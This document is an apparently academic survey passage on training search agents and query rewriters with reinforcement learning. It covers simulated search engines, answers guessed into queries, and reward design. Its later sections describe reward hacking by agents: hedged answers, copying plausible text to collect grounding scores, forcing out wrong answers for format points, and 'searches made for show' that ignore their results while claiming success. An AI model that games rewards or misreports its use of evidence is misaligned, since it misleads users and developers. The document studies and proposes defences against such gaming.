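DeepResearcher shows how demanding it is to train with live web search. Each training step ran 16 rollouts for each of 256 questions, 4,096 in total, and each rollout could search or browse up to ten times. Zheng and colleagues spread this work over 50 servers. Search providers imposed limits such as 200 requests per second, and some websites blocked the program or sent it irrelevant text. The system retried failed requests and reused the results of identical queries for a set period, such as seven days. The rewards must still contain some noise, since a good query can lose its reward when a website fails to load.

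DeepResearcher, a 7-billion-parameter agent, trained with live web search on questions that its starting model had failed to answer from memory in ten attempts. On Bamboogle, a judge model accepted 72.8% of its answers, compared with 65.6% for R1-Searcher, which had trained on Wikipedia but used web search in the test. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that training with live web search is essential. But the two agents also trained on different questions, and R1-Searcher's web searches covered only Wikipedia, while DeepResearcher could choose pages from anywhere on the web. Some Bamboogle questions have answers outside Wikipedia, so the difference in search coverage alone could explain much of the gap.

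A more controlled comparison found a much smaller benefit. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) trained two copies of an agent that handles images and text, one on a local Wikipedia collection and one with live Google results. The Google-trained copy was 1.88 percentage points more accurate on average over five benchmarks, but local training was 13 times faster. Both copies received a reward for intermediate steps, which may have helped the local one transfer. *SAGE* (2026) likewise reports that training on Wikipedia carried over when agents switched to Google.

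### Learning to search without a search engine

ZeroSearch avoids search fees during the agent's training by imitating the search engine, though its developers needed real searches to prepare the imitation. They first had a language model answer questions using a real engine and asked a judge whether each returned document contained enough information to answer its query. They then trained a second model to write either useful or useless ("noisy") documents. This model writes five short documents for each query. Its prompt includes the user's original question, the correct answer, and an instruction to make the documents useful or noisy.

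The chance of noisy results at step $i$ of $m$ is

$$p_i=p_s+\frac{4^{i/m}-1}{3}\,(p_e-p_s)$$

where $p_s$ and $p_e$ are the chances at the start and the end. For the 7-billion-parameter agents these were 0 and 0.75, so the chance was 0.25 halfway through and rose quickly after that. A gradual increase gave better results than a constant chance of 0.5, by 1.9 points for one 3-billion-parameter agent and 1.2 for another. But the gradual schedules for these smaller agents ended at 0.25 and 0.5, so they also contained less noise overall. The comparison doesn't show that the order mattered.

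The next table shows how well 3-billion-parameter agents answered questions using the real Google after training with different engines. The costs are estimates for a run of about 64,000 searches over 12 hours.

| Engine used in training | Exact match with Google (%) | Cost of searches |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 3 billion parameters | 30.5 | $17.70 |
| Imitation, 7 billion parameters | 33.5 | $35.40 |
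| Imitation, 14 billion parameters | 34.5 | $70.80 |
| Google | 32.8 | $586.70 |

Training with ZeroSearch's largest imitator also beat training with Google for all five other models tested, by 0.5 to 3.6 points. Sun and colleagues attribute this to ZeroSearch's control over the documents, since Google's results can be too poor early in training and too easy later.

The imitator is given the answer, and the instruction in its prompt determines whether it writes useful results. The program chooses that instruction without regard to the query, so better wording doesn't reliably bring back better results, and the agent has little reason to improve it. If this agent still matches one trained with Google, then training with Google probably taught little about wording either, at least for these questions. Both agents may mainly have learned when to search, how to break up a question and how to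 use the results.

One ZeroSearch agent, asked for the birthplace of Clara Novello's father, searched for exactly that. After the results gave his name, it searched for "place of birth of Vincent Novello". Both queries are in plain English that any search engine could handle.

Imitated documents can also contain false statements. One "useful" set of results correctly named Tom Dumoulin as runner-up in the 2018 Tour de France but put Geraint Thomas, who won the race, in third place. Training masks such text, so the agent doesn't learn to repeat it, but the agent is still rewarded for finding the expected answer in documents that contain other errors.

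Training with a simulated search engine can teach agents habits that real search would not. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), researchers deliberately left details out of the simulated result summaries. Agents trained on these summaries went from opening 2.5 full pages per task to 4.0, while agents trained with a live engine went from 2.5 to 1.5 because real summaries often contained enough information. Both groups learned to make fewer searches. The simulated training produced a slightly better score, and *SearchGym* (2026) also reports good transfer from a simulated environment to the live web. But opening more pages takes time and may not help a user with a simple question.

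### What a tuned query means for the user

People often want to check how a system searched. The query "Dwyane Wade current team" is clear at a glance, but the "God's Plan" paragraph mixes the user's request with facts the model supplied, and a reader can't easily tell which parts matter to the search. Retrieval rewards don't penalise queries for being hard to check. As Coelho et al. point out, people write rewrites to be readable rather than to suit a retriever. The strange repetitions of the 2018 question-rewriting agent were an extreme case of the same problem.

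A query can also adapt to the collection in ways the user did not intend. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a user asked what would happen to the US dollar if it were no longer the world's reserve currency. The rewriter's first query was a long essay, which scored zero. After seeing that the collection contained company filings, the rewriter used more financial language. Its fourth query, which also included "corporate financial strategies", scored 0.937. The user had not mentioned corporate strategies. Adding them may have been the only way to find anything relevant in that collection, but a user who wanted an economist's view would need to know that the question had changed. Showing the user's question next to the final query would make such changes easier to spot.

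A rewriter can also become less useful when the search engine improves. On RAGBench, Contriever scored 56.3 with its best single-search rewriter, while Qwen3-Embedding scored 61.5 with the users' own questions. Training a rewriter for Qwen3-Embedding added only 2.6 points. DeepRetrieval similarly gained little with a dense retriever that had already been trained on the same data. A company that upgrades its retriever should test the old rewriter against its users' unedited questions before deciding whether to retrain it.

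## Queries that contain the expected answer

Jiang and colleagues use the term "knowledge injection" for cases where a language model writes answer information from its own memory into a search query. For example, one rewriter turned "Who wrote God's Plan?" into a paragraph naming Drake before it searched. A correct guess can lead straight to good evidence, but rewarding it can favour queries that match the recorded answer over queries that express what the user wanted to know.

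### The shortest route to the reward

For question answering, DeepRetrieval's reward depends on the rank of the first passage that contains an accepted answer as a string. One question from Natural Questions is "who did the music for the new blade runner film". The accepted answers are "Hans Zimmer" and "Benjamin Wallfisch", who composed the score for *Blade Runner 2049*. The retriever, BM25, searches 21 million Wikipedia passages of up to 100 words each. The table applies the published reward levels to four possible queries, but the ranks are invented.

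| Query | First passage that names Zimmer or Wallfisch | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| new Blade Runner film music | Rank 12, the film's credits | 4.0 |
| Blade Runner 2049 score composer | Rank 3, the film's credits | 5.0 |
| Hans Zimmer | Rank 1, Zimmer's early life | 5.0 |
| Vangelis | Rank 400, a list of film composers | 0.5 |

The query "Hans Zimmer" earns the full reward without mentioning Blade Runner 2049. BM25 ranks passages by the query's words, so nearly every top result will contain the name, and the reward program checks only for the name. The query about the film's score earns no more, although it retrieves the credits that would answer the user's question. Vangelis would be a plausible but wrong guess, because he composed the music for the original 1982 film.

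A policy is more likely to add a guess to the question's words than to replace them. Even then, a rare name strongly affects BM25 scores. If "Zimmer" appears in 2,000 of the 21 million passages and "music" in a million, their idf weights are 9.3 and 3.0, so the surname counts for about as much as three words as common as "music".

Whether a guess raises the expected reward depends on how well the question works without it. Suppose the plain question puts the first hit at rank 12, for a reward of 4.0. A correct guess moves the hit into the top five, for 5.0, and a wrong one pushes it down to rank 30, for 2.0. If $p$ is the chance that the guess is right, guessing pays when

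$$5p+2(1-p)>4,$$

which means that $p$ must exceed two-thirds. Now suppose the plain question puts the hit at rank 30, and a wrong guess pushes it to rank 60, for a reward of 1.0. Guessing then pays when $5p+(1-p)>2$, or whenever $p$ exceeds one-quarter. On hard questions, training can therefore favour guesses that are wrong most of the time, and each wrong guess makes the results worse for a user who was already badly served.

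A reward based on labelled passages encourages the agent less to guess the answer in its query. Many passages mention Hans Zimmer, so his name alone would probably miss the one that is labelled, and the query would have to keep some detail about the film. Search-R1 rewards an exact match on the final answer, which an agent can earn from memory even if no retrieved passage contains the name.

### How often DeepRetrieval guessed the answer

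Jiang and colleagues measured knowledge injection on three question-answering datasets. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the user's question, the rewritten query and the list of accepted answers. They asked it whether any part of the query matched or paraphrased an accepted answer, and whether the query-writing model must have used prior knowledge to write that part. If both were true, Claude deleted only the guessed words. The researchers then compared the search results for the original and cleaned queries.

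The example in Claude's instructions is the question of how many people lived in New York City in 2020. The rewritten query combines "population" or "residents" with the city, the year and "8 million". The accepted answers are all close to 8.25 million. Claude should treat "8 million" as a guess at the answer and remove it, so the check also covers approximate answers.

The table shows how often a passage containing the answer appeared in the top five results, the range that earns full reward. All the models wrote out their reasoning first. The last two rows give DeepRetrieval's injection rates, for which the paper reports two sets of figures.

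| | Natural Questions (%) | TriviaQA (%) | SQuAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own question | 43.8 | 66.3 | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 45.8 | 61.2 | 46.4 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 73.3 | 49.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.1 | 71.7 | 48.1 |
| DeepRetrieval | 57.5 | 73.2 | 59.4 |
| *Queries with an injected answer, main text* | 22.1 | 41.5 | 4.6 |
| *Queries with an injected answer, appendix* | 33.4 | 56.9 | 10.5 |

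The paper does not explain why the two sets of rates differ. Slides by its lead author, Jiang, repeat the main text's figures for TriviaQA and SQuAD. In both sets, DeepRetrieval guessed most often on TriviaQA and least often on SQuAD.

Removing the guessed answers from the queries left retrieval fairly strong on Natural Questions, so much of the 13.7-point gain over the user's own wording came from better phrasing. On TriviaQA, retrieval fell sharply, and Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement there to the guesses. On SQuAD, removing them made little difference.

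Jiang and colleagues call this pattern adaptive because the policy guessed more where guessing helped. The SQuAD results support that description. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet added answers to their queries fairly often on SQuAD, and their queries did worse than the users' own questions. SQuAD's questions already share many words with the passages, so extra words can easily hurt retrieval, and DeepRetrieval seems to have learned to add few. But the users' questions worked even better on TriviaQA than on SQuAD, and DeepRetrieval guessed most on TriviaQA. It may have guessed more there because trivia questions ask about well-known facts, which a language model is more likely to have stored.

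A policy can adapt to the reward without adapting to the user. The reward would produce the same pattern if the policy had learned only when its guesses were likely to match the gold string. The TriviaQA result is therefore better evidence of what the model remembers than of how well it searches.

Both sets of rates also understate how often the policy guesses. Claude counts only queries that contain an accepted answer, so it leaves out wrong guesses, such as a query that names Vangelis for the new film. If 60% of the policy's guesses on TriviaQA were right, correct guesses in 41.5% of queries would mean that the policy guessed in about 69% of them.

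The cleaned queries, by contrast, may understate how well the policy could search without guessing. When retrieval depends mostly on a guessed name, the policy gains less reward for including other useful words. Deleting the name then leaves a weaker query than the policy might have written if it had trained without guesses.

Some overlap with the answer is normal even when people write the queries. *Can Synthetic Query Rewrites Capture User Intent Better than Humans* (2025) measured leakage in conversational search as the share of names and other entities in a rewrite that come only from the gold documents and answers. Human rewrites had about 6% leakage. GPT-4o had the highest leakage, and the methods that produced better rewrites also tended to leak more. These percentages are not directly comparable with DeepRetrieval's, which count queries rather than entities, but they suggest that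 it is unrealistic to expect no leakage from a rewriter.

### When the string is a poor record of the answer

A passage can contain the answer string without answering the question. In one of DeepRetrieval's examples, a user asks for another term for "pivot mounting", and the accepted answer is "trunnion". The first passage containing that word is about hydraulic cylinders. It lists trunnion mounts as one common type of pivot mount, along with clevises and spherical bearings, so it doesn't show that the two terms mean the same thing. This passage ranks 28th when the user's own question is the query, which would earn a reward of 2.0. Adding "trunnion" to the query would probably retrieve more passages containing the word and earn a higher reward, even if none of them defined it.

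Short answers make the check still weaker. In one TriviaQA sample, the question is what number *Star Trek* film *The Wrath of Khan* was, and "II", "2" and "two" are all accepted. If 30% of passages contain one of these strings, the chance that at least one of five unrelated passages does is $1-0.7^5$, or 83%. Most queries would then get the full reward, even if they had nothing to do with the question, so the policy would learn little about searching from it. In a SQuAD sample, the question is which player led the Denver Broncos with 105 receptions, and the surname "Thomas" alone is accepted, so a passage about the judge Clarence Thomas would count as a hit.

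Other labels were once right but are now out of date. For another Natural Questions sample, "who is currently the longest serving supreme court justice", the only accepted answer is "Anthony Kennedy". Clarence Thomas became the longest-serving US Supreme Court justice when Kennedy retired in July 2018. DeepRetrieval's Wikipedia collection dates from 20 December 2018, so the label was out of date even for the documents the model searched. Suppose a query naming Thomas finds its first mention of Kennedy at rank eight, while a query naming Kennedy finds one at rank one. The rewards are 4.0 and 5.0 respectively, so training favours the query with the outdated answer.

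Even with the outdated label, the policy can occasionally earn a reward for retrieving the right page. A passage stating that Thomas became the senior justice when Anthony Kennedy retired contains the gold string and also answers the user's question. But the policy would receive the same reward for a passage about Kennedy's childhood.

A guess in the query also makes an outdated fact harder to correct. If the query uses the user's own words, an updated collection can supply a new answer without any change to the model. But if the policy has learned to write "Anthony Kennedy", the retriever will still favour pages about Kennedy after the update. The reader model then receives several passages about the wrong person, which could make the mistake look well supported.

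The question is also ambiguous. "Supreme court" could mean the court of another country, and a user there might have expected the search engine to use their location. "The new Blade Runner film" will refer to a different film if the studio makes another. Annotators can record several answers, as they did for a SQuAD question about where Super Bowl 50 took place, which accepts both the stadium and the city. A policy can still earn the full reward by finding only one of them, even if the user needs the other. For example, it could find only the city when a fan planning a visit needs the stadium.

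Many questions have no short answer, such as why the filmmakers chose Zimmer, how the new score differs from Vangelis's, or whether critics liked it. No single string shows that a passage answers these questions, so datasets with short gold answers tend to leave them out. A policy trained only on such datasets isn't trained to find explanations or disagreements. If it treats every question as a request for a name or a date, it may search for a likely answer when the user wanted several points of view.

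Literature search is less exposed to this problem because a systematic review may have dozens of relevant studies, and a policy cannot sum them up in a single search phrase. It can still add terms that the relevant studies are likely to share, as DeepRetrieval may have done when it restricted a search to randomised trials. Rewards based on clicks don't use a gold answer, but as the online shops show, they can favour a tempting substitute over what the shopper asked for.

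### Search agents that start from their own guesses

A query rewriter that puts a guessed answer in its query can spoil one search, but an agent chooses each query based on the last, so an early guess can affect all its later steps. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested whether recent agents discover answers on the web or mostly use it to confirm answers they already have. The agents were built on general models such as Kimi-K2.6, GLM 5.1, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

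The researchers first took away all search tools. MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of the questions on the web-research test BrowseComp correctly in at least one of four attempts. The average across six models and four benchmarks was 38.9%. Final scores with search therefore reflect both stored knowledge and search skill. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% on BrowseComp without tools, but search added 49.4 points to its score, compared with 28.5 for MiniMax.

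They then removed every document that supported the right answer from the BrowseComp-Plus collection and let the agents search the rest, which were irrelevant or misleading. The agents' average success rate was 26.1% without search and 6.2% with it. All six models did worse when they searched, and Kimi-K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%.

*LiveBrowseComp* interprets the fall as a sign that agents use search to confirm their guesses and struggle when they find no support. But an agent could also score lower because it searches carefully, finds no evidence and tells the user so, which earns no credit, while guessing from memory sometimes does. *Demystifying Deep Search* criticises single success rates because they don't show whether an agent searched badly, used its knowledge badly or refused to answer when it should not have. The misleading documents could also lead an agent to abandon a correct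 belief, which would be a failure to judge evidence and not necessarily a habit of seeking confirmation.

The researchers found more direct evidence by tracing where the main information in each query first appeared. For every model they examined, more than half of the queries used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. The share rose above 60% in later rounds, even though the agents had read many more documents by then. When a search returned supporting evidence, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

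A query that comes from the model's reasoning may name a possible intermediate step, such as a film title, or try a different approach after a failed search, without guessing the answer. People also search this way. The measure shows that agents' queries come more from their own reasoning than from the retrieved documents, but not how many of those queries were premature guesses at the answer.

The LiveBrowseComp benchmark removes the advantage of memory by using 335 human-written questions about events from the preceding 90 days, including sports matches, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities. It excludes widely reported events and anything that someone could work out from older information. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, scores were about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and the ranking of the models changed.

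Obscure, recent facts may appear on fewer pages, which would make them harder to find regardless of what a model remembers. But human searchers needed about as much effort for these questions as for BrowseComp's, so greater difficulty probably does not explain the whole drop.

*LiveBrowseComp* tested finished models whose developers combined pretraining, imitation and reinforcement learning in different ways, so it can't show that rewards for correct answers caused the agents to rely on their guesses. A model pretrained on much of the web may rely on its guesses before it receives any reward.

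### What a wrong guess does to a search

Two experiments from November 2026 planted a wrong answer and tracked its effects. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, invented small fictional worlds so that the agents could not answer from memory. Each world had 19 to 29 short documents. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. An agent could search or open a document up to eight times in total before it had to answer.

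The table compares runs with and without the wrong suggestion. Counter-evidence is a document that supports the correct answer and contradicts the suggested one. Negative numbers mean the agent did slightly better with the wrong suggestion.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Drop in runs whose results included counter-evidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 |
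| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The wrong guess made the two GPT models' queries much less likely to find a document that could have corrected it. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku found counter-evidence about as often as before but still gave more wrong answers, so their problem came later, in which documents they opened or how they weighed the evidence. The three larger Claude models did no worse, which shows that a wrong guess doesn't have to mislead a search agent.

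Telling an agent to look harder for opposing evidence does not reliably fix the problem. In exploratory tests of such instructions, some agents opened more counter-evidence and became less accurate, while others became more accurate with little change in what they opened.

Xiao and Yu also tested how agents behave after a line of search has failed, comparing agents given a history of ten unproductive steps with agents given an equally long neutral history. With the unproductive history, the share of runs in which the agent changed strategy fell by 0 to 17 percentage points for eight of the nine models and by 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next. A wrong guess can therefore do more harm than wasting a few queries, because some agents are less likely to change strategy once they have started to pursue it.

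The wrong guesses in those worlds came from a user. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) used the models' own mistakes, which are closer to knowledge injection. They had four open models answer BrowseComp-Plus questions from memory, then put each wrong answer back into the conversation and asked the model to answer again.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave four models passages that included the right answer, instead of having them search. When the conversation showed the model's earlier answer stated confidently, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 percentage points. When a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss. Unlike Nemotron, gpt-oss declined to answer more often than it repeated the mistake.

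Models chose the planted answer more often when the evidence was incomplete. When the passages were on the right topic but contained neither the correct answer nor the planted one, the planted answer made up 81.8% of definite answers after a confident statement and 58.6% after a hedged one ("My best guess is..."). When the passages held part of the evidence but not the final answer, these shares fell to 53.2% and 29.5%.

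In further tests, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron ran their own searches. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the recall of documents containing the answer by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with a margin of error of more than ±5 points. A recall reward would have scored the longer list as clearly better.

Putting the right page at the top of the first results also helped less than one might expect, because the agents often didn't open it. Placing the decisive passage directly in the agent's instructions worked much better, raising accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron compared with an irrelevant passage. Even so, Nemotron used up its searches and gave no answer in 19 of 51 runs. This test had only about 25 questions per model, so the exact gains are uncertain.

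Together, the two studies suggest that a model can keep a wrong guess even when retrieval works well. This applies to query rewriters as well as agents. If a rewriter adds a wrong name to a query, the reader receives a biased set of documents and may fail to correct the error. But these experiments also used models that had already been trained, so they show the effects of guessing but not whether a particular reward made it more common.

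### When a guess is a fair hypothesis

People who know something about a subject usually search for the answer they expect. A doctor who suspects a rare disease searches for its name and checks whether the symptoms fit. Language models have stored many facts, and writing queries without using them would waste searches and make some documents almost impossible to find.

A guess can also help when its details are wrong. The invented passages that Xu and colleagues used as queries share vocabulary and style with real passages, so they may retrieve the right page even if they contain the wrong name. On this view, DeepRetrieval learned by trial and error a technique that engineers already use.

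The defence is convincing when the search could prove the guess wrong. Suppose a model is 60% sure that Hans Zimmer composed the music. If it searches for "Hans Zimmer" alone, passages with his name will come back whether or not he worked on the film, so the model should still be 60% sure afterwards. If it searches for "Hans Zimmer Blade Runner 2049 composer", it might find a passage crediting him 90% of the time if he did compose the score and 5% of the time if he did not. After finding such a passage, the model should raise its confidence to

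$$\frac{0.6\times0.9}{0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.05}=0.96.$$

Both queries contain the same guess, but only the one that mentions the film tests it. If the guess is right, DeepRetrieval's reward is 5.0 for either query as long as the name appears in the top five. The reward does not encourage the policy to choose the query that would reveal a wrong guess.

A person or model must also check the guess against the retrieved evidence and reject it if the evidence doesn't support it. DeepRetrieval's rewriter stops after writing its query, so this task falls to whoever uses the results. A reader model might notice that none of the passages about Vangelis mentions the new film. An agent can also try another query, provided it behaves more like Sonnet 5 than GPT-5.6 Luna in Xiao and Yu's test. Searching with the user's own words as well would make evidence against a guess more likely to appear.

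Guessing is hardest to justify when the facts have changed since the model's training data, because a confident guess may be out of date. It is also hard to justify when the user is searching to check something a language model told them. If the same model writes the query and inserts the same belief, the search is no longer an independent check. On a disputed question, a query built around one answer tends to retrieve that side's best arguments, although the user may have wanted to read both sides.

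### The missing comparison

None of the experiments described above trained one model with different definitions of success and measured how often it put guessed answers in its queries before and after. Jiang and colleagues discuss the injection rates of DeepRetrieval, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not the rate of Qwen2.5-3B before it was trained to become DeepRetrieval. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether training created, strengthened or merely preserved the habit behind the 41.5% rate on TriviaQA. Zhao, Ding and colleagues compared a trained search agent's queries with those of the untrained model, but they measured which documents the queries found, not where the words in the queries came from.

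A suitable study would train copies of the same model on the same questions, with the same search engine, changing only the reward:

- one copy would earn its reward when a passage contained the gold string
- another would earn it only when a judge confirmed that the passage answered the question
- a further copy would train on the string reward, but a program would delete guessed answers from each query before running it

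The researchers would count both right and wrong guesses before and after training. They would need test questions that the starting model could answer from memory and others about events too recent for it to know. If the copy trained on string matches guessed more than the copy trained with the judge, and did worse on recent events, the string reward would be the likely cause. If every copy guessed about as often as the starting model, the guessing would have come from earlier training. The people who asked the questions would also have to rate the results, because neither string matching nor the judge can determine whether a search met a need they hadn't stated.

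Jiang and colleagues' method for deleting guesses could be used for the third copy, though calling a large model for every training query would be slow. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) uses a faster test when training a model to rewrite mathematics problems. It computes the ratio of how predictable the correct answer is from the rewritten problem to how predictable it is from the original, and penalises the rewriter when this ratio exceeds 5. The test also catches paraphrased answers that a string comparison would miss. Rewriters trained with thresholds from 2 to 7 performed about equally well.

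The same penalty would be harder to apply to search. A rewritten mathematics problem should not make the answer easier to predict, but a good search query often does. Changing "the new blade runner film" to "Blade Runner 2049" makes "Hans Zimmer" much easier to predict, although the query doesn't name him and any user would welcome the change. A penalty for search would have to allow queries that identify the subject while discouraging those that assume the answer, and the right threshold might differ between questions.

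## Raising the reward without searching better

A policy can earn reward without searching well by writing a guessed answer into its query, and researchers have found other ways. Scoring well on the reward as written without doing what the designers wanted is called specification gaming, or reward hacking. An agent that performs poorly may instead have failed to learn. To tell the two apart, developers need a second measure that isn't part of the reward, such as accuracy on held-out questions.

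| Reward during training | Independent measure | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The agent is learning |
| Rises | Stalls or falls | Gaming, or memorising the training questions |
| Stalls or falls | Stalls or falls | Failure to learn |

The numbers alone can't separate gaming from memorising, so developers also have to look at what the agent did to earn the reward.

### The collapse under token-F1

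Xu, Lu and colleagues attributed the collapse of training under token-F1 to the agent answering less often. As the score dropped, the share of rollouts with an answer also fell, while accuracy among those rollouts hardly changed. They concluded that the agent had learned to avoid answering because no answer and a wrong answer both receive zero reward.

This looks more like a failure to learn than gaming, because the reward fell. Under token-F1, any answer that might share a word with the gold answer has a higher expected reward than no answer. Exact match also gives zero for both a wrong answer and no answer, yet training with it was more stable. The equal rewards may explain why the agent didn't recover on questions it couldn't answer, but they don't explain what started the decline.

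The table shows how much their deductions for never searching and never answering helped, as averages over seven datasets.

| Reward in training | 7B, exact match (%) | 7B, token-F1 (%) | 3B, exact match (%) | 3B, token-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-F1 | 39.1 | 47.1 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| Exact match | 42.2 | 49.6 | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| Token-F1 with deductions | 42.9 | 52.5 | 32.1 | 40.0 |

Plain token-F1 was the worst reward even when token-F1 was also the evaluation metric. The researchers applied the two deductions together, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

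In DeepResearcher, Zheng and colleagues also trained on token-F1, but they gave a reward of −1 to any rollout with a formatting error, such as a missing tag. An agent would presumably have earned −1 for giving no answer and 0 for a wrong one. That penalty may be why token-F1 worked for them.

An agent can game token-F1 by hedging. Suppose it assigns a 50% probability to each of 1982 and 1983 as a film's release year. If it names one year, its expected reward is 0.5. If it answers "1982 1983", it is certain to earn 0.67, because half its words are right and it has covered the whole gold answer. Early in training, answers were about 18% longer with token-F1 than with exact match, which could come from hedging or from writing out fuller names.

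### Side rewards that are easier to earn than the answer

Many developers add small rewards for good habits. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, describes a search agent with 4 billion parameters and this reward:

$$R=F_1+w_g\,g-w_c\,c-w_d\,d-w_a\,a$$

Here $g$ measures how much of the answer's wording appears in the retrieved passages. The other terms penalise tool calls ($c$), repeated queries ($d$) and badly formed calls ($a$).

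At step 500, the agent's exact match on held-out questions averaged about 26.8%. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact match had fallen to about 19.9%. The agent was making about one query per question, and its grounding score was about 88%. An answer copied from a retrieved passage counts as grounded whether or not it is correct, so an agent could score well by searching once and copying something plausible. Training broke down around step 1,300 as outputs grew too long. Verma doubled the length limit, but training broke down again about a hundred steps later, which suggested that the reward was the cause.

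Verma's repair makes the side rewards depend on correctness:

$$R=F_1+F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,\left(w_g\,g-w_c\,c-w_d\,d-w_a\,a\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ is the same squeezing function as in Nogueira and Cho's network. The multiplier $F_1\sigma(F_1)$, called a gate, is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a perfect one. This smooth gate gives some credit for partly correct answers. Reinforcement learning uses only the reward's value, so the reward doesn't need to be differentiable, although Verma gives differentiability as one reason to prefer a smooth gate.

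The gate also removes the penalties when the answer is wrong, so an agent that fails after twenty repeated queries earns the same zero as one that fails after a single good query.

These are one person's runs, and the measurements are rough. Verma's early tests used about 36 questions per dataset, so chance could account for part of a seven-point fall. Two later tests of the final agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged about 30.8% and 23.1%, a difference Verma has not resolved.

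A larger project ran into the same problem. *QuarkMedSearch* (Lin, Liang et al., 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter Alibaba agent that researches medical questions in Chinese. Its first reward added a small score for correct formatting to the score for a correct answer. The format score rose steadily, while correctness fluctuated without a clear trend. The agent had learned to force out an answer before it ran out of room, even a wrong one, because it could still earn the format score.

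The training used GRPO, which removes the scale of the rewards. When every answer in a group is wrong, even a tiny format score therefore determines which rollouts training favours. Hard questions produce many such groups.

The repaired reward gives nothing for a wrong answer:

| | Correct formatting | Incorrect formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

Correctness then rose steadily, and formatting improved with it. Lin, Liang and colleagues show this comparison only as curves, so the size of the benefit is unclear. They do report numbers for the agent before and after reinforcement learning with the repaired reward. Accuracy rose from 55.4% to 57.6% on BrowseComp-ZH and from 52.2% to 55.7% on their own medical benchmark, a gain of about five of the 140 questions. On BrowseComp-ZH, the average number of tool calls per correct answer fell from 28.1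 to 24.0.

Wan and colleagues gave a similar bonus for finishing, even with a wrong answer, and it made almost no difference. The length of the task may explain this. Before reinforcement learning, QuarkMedSearch finished within its limits on only 58% of the English BrowseComp questions. A bonus for finishing would have much less effect on an agent that already finishes nearly every time.

Developers sometimes want to reward effort itself, because a search engine that is sensitive to wording may require many attempts. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, made this bonus conditional from the start. A judge model gives the answer a grade $y$ of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and before deductions for bad formatting and repetition the reward is

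$$R=0.9\,y\,\left(1+\min(0.005\,N,\;0.15)\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of tool calls. A wrong answer earns nothing however many calls the agent makes. A fully correct answer earns 0.945 after ten calls and 0.99 after twenty, and the bonus stops growing at thirty.

Even with the gate, the model can raise its reward without searching better. If every rollout in a group is correct, the rollouts may differ mainly in their number of calls. Normalisation then turns a reward gap of 0.045 into a strong incentive to search for longer, even on easy questions. AdaSearch reports the opposite problem with a small penalty for each search.

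The trained 9-billion-parameter LexiHorizon agent raised accuracy on the Xbench test from 51.1% to 59.8%. It averaged about 55 calls in an analysis of its searches, so the bonus can't be the only reason they were long. The gate is a sensible precaution, but nobody has measured its effect, because Nong and colleagues never trained a version without the bonus or one with an unconditional bonus. The amount of text the agent could hold mattered much more, and halving it cut Xbench accuracy to 22.8%.

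### Searches made for show

An agent can also search and then ignore the results. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this tool-call hacking. The agent uses its tools in the correct format and answers correctly, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. The two symptoms they describe are relying on very few tools and making calls whose results aren't used in the answer.

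To study the first, they retrained DeepResearcher with a wider choice of information sources. The retrained agent made 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the tool that opens web pages. On five of seven datasets, a judge model accepted fewer answers from the retrained agent than from the original DeepResearcher.

This is weak evidence of gaming. An agent can often answer a short factual question from the result summaries alone, and the Qwen-AgentWorld agents that trained with a live search engine also learned to open fewer pages. An agent may rely on one tool because that tool is the most useful, or because the agent didn't try the others enough during training.

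The second, more telling symptom appeared when Ma, Huang and colleagues kept the structure of the search results but replaced their text with the single word "content". DeepResearcher still wrote that it had found the information and would now check something else. They describe this as a consistent pattern, but they give one example and no rate.

Their remedy, also called Proof-of-Use, tests during training whether the agent's view of the evidence depends on what the evidence contains:

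1. After each search, the agent must state whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the documents it means to use.
2. The program picks one of these steps at random and records $q$, the probability the agent gave to "yes, helpful".
3. If the agent had said yes, the program replaces the text of the cited documents with unrelated passages and measures the new probability, $q'$. The reward is $q-q'$.
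4. If the agent had said no, the program replaces one document with a generated passage that looks relevant. The reward is $q'-q$.

If the agent is 90% sure that a document helps but only 15% sure after the swap, it earns the difference, 0.75. An agent that approves of everything it retrieves earns about zero, because the swap barely changes its confidence.

The total reward is the average of this score, a score for valid citations, and a score for the answer. Early in training, the answer score depends mostly on whether the cited documents support the answer. As the agent answers more questions correctly, the weight moves to correctness.

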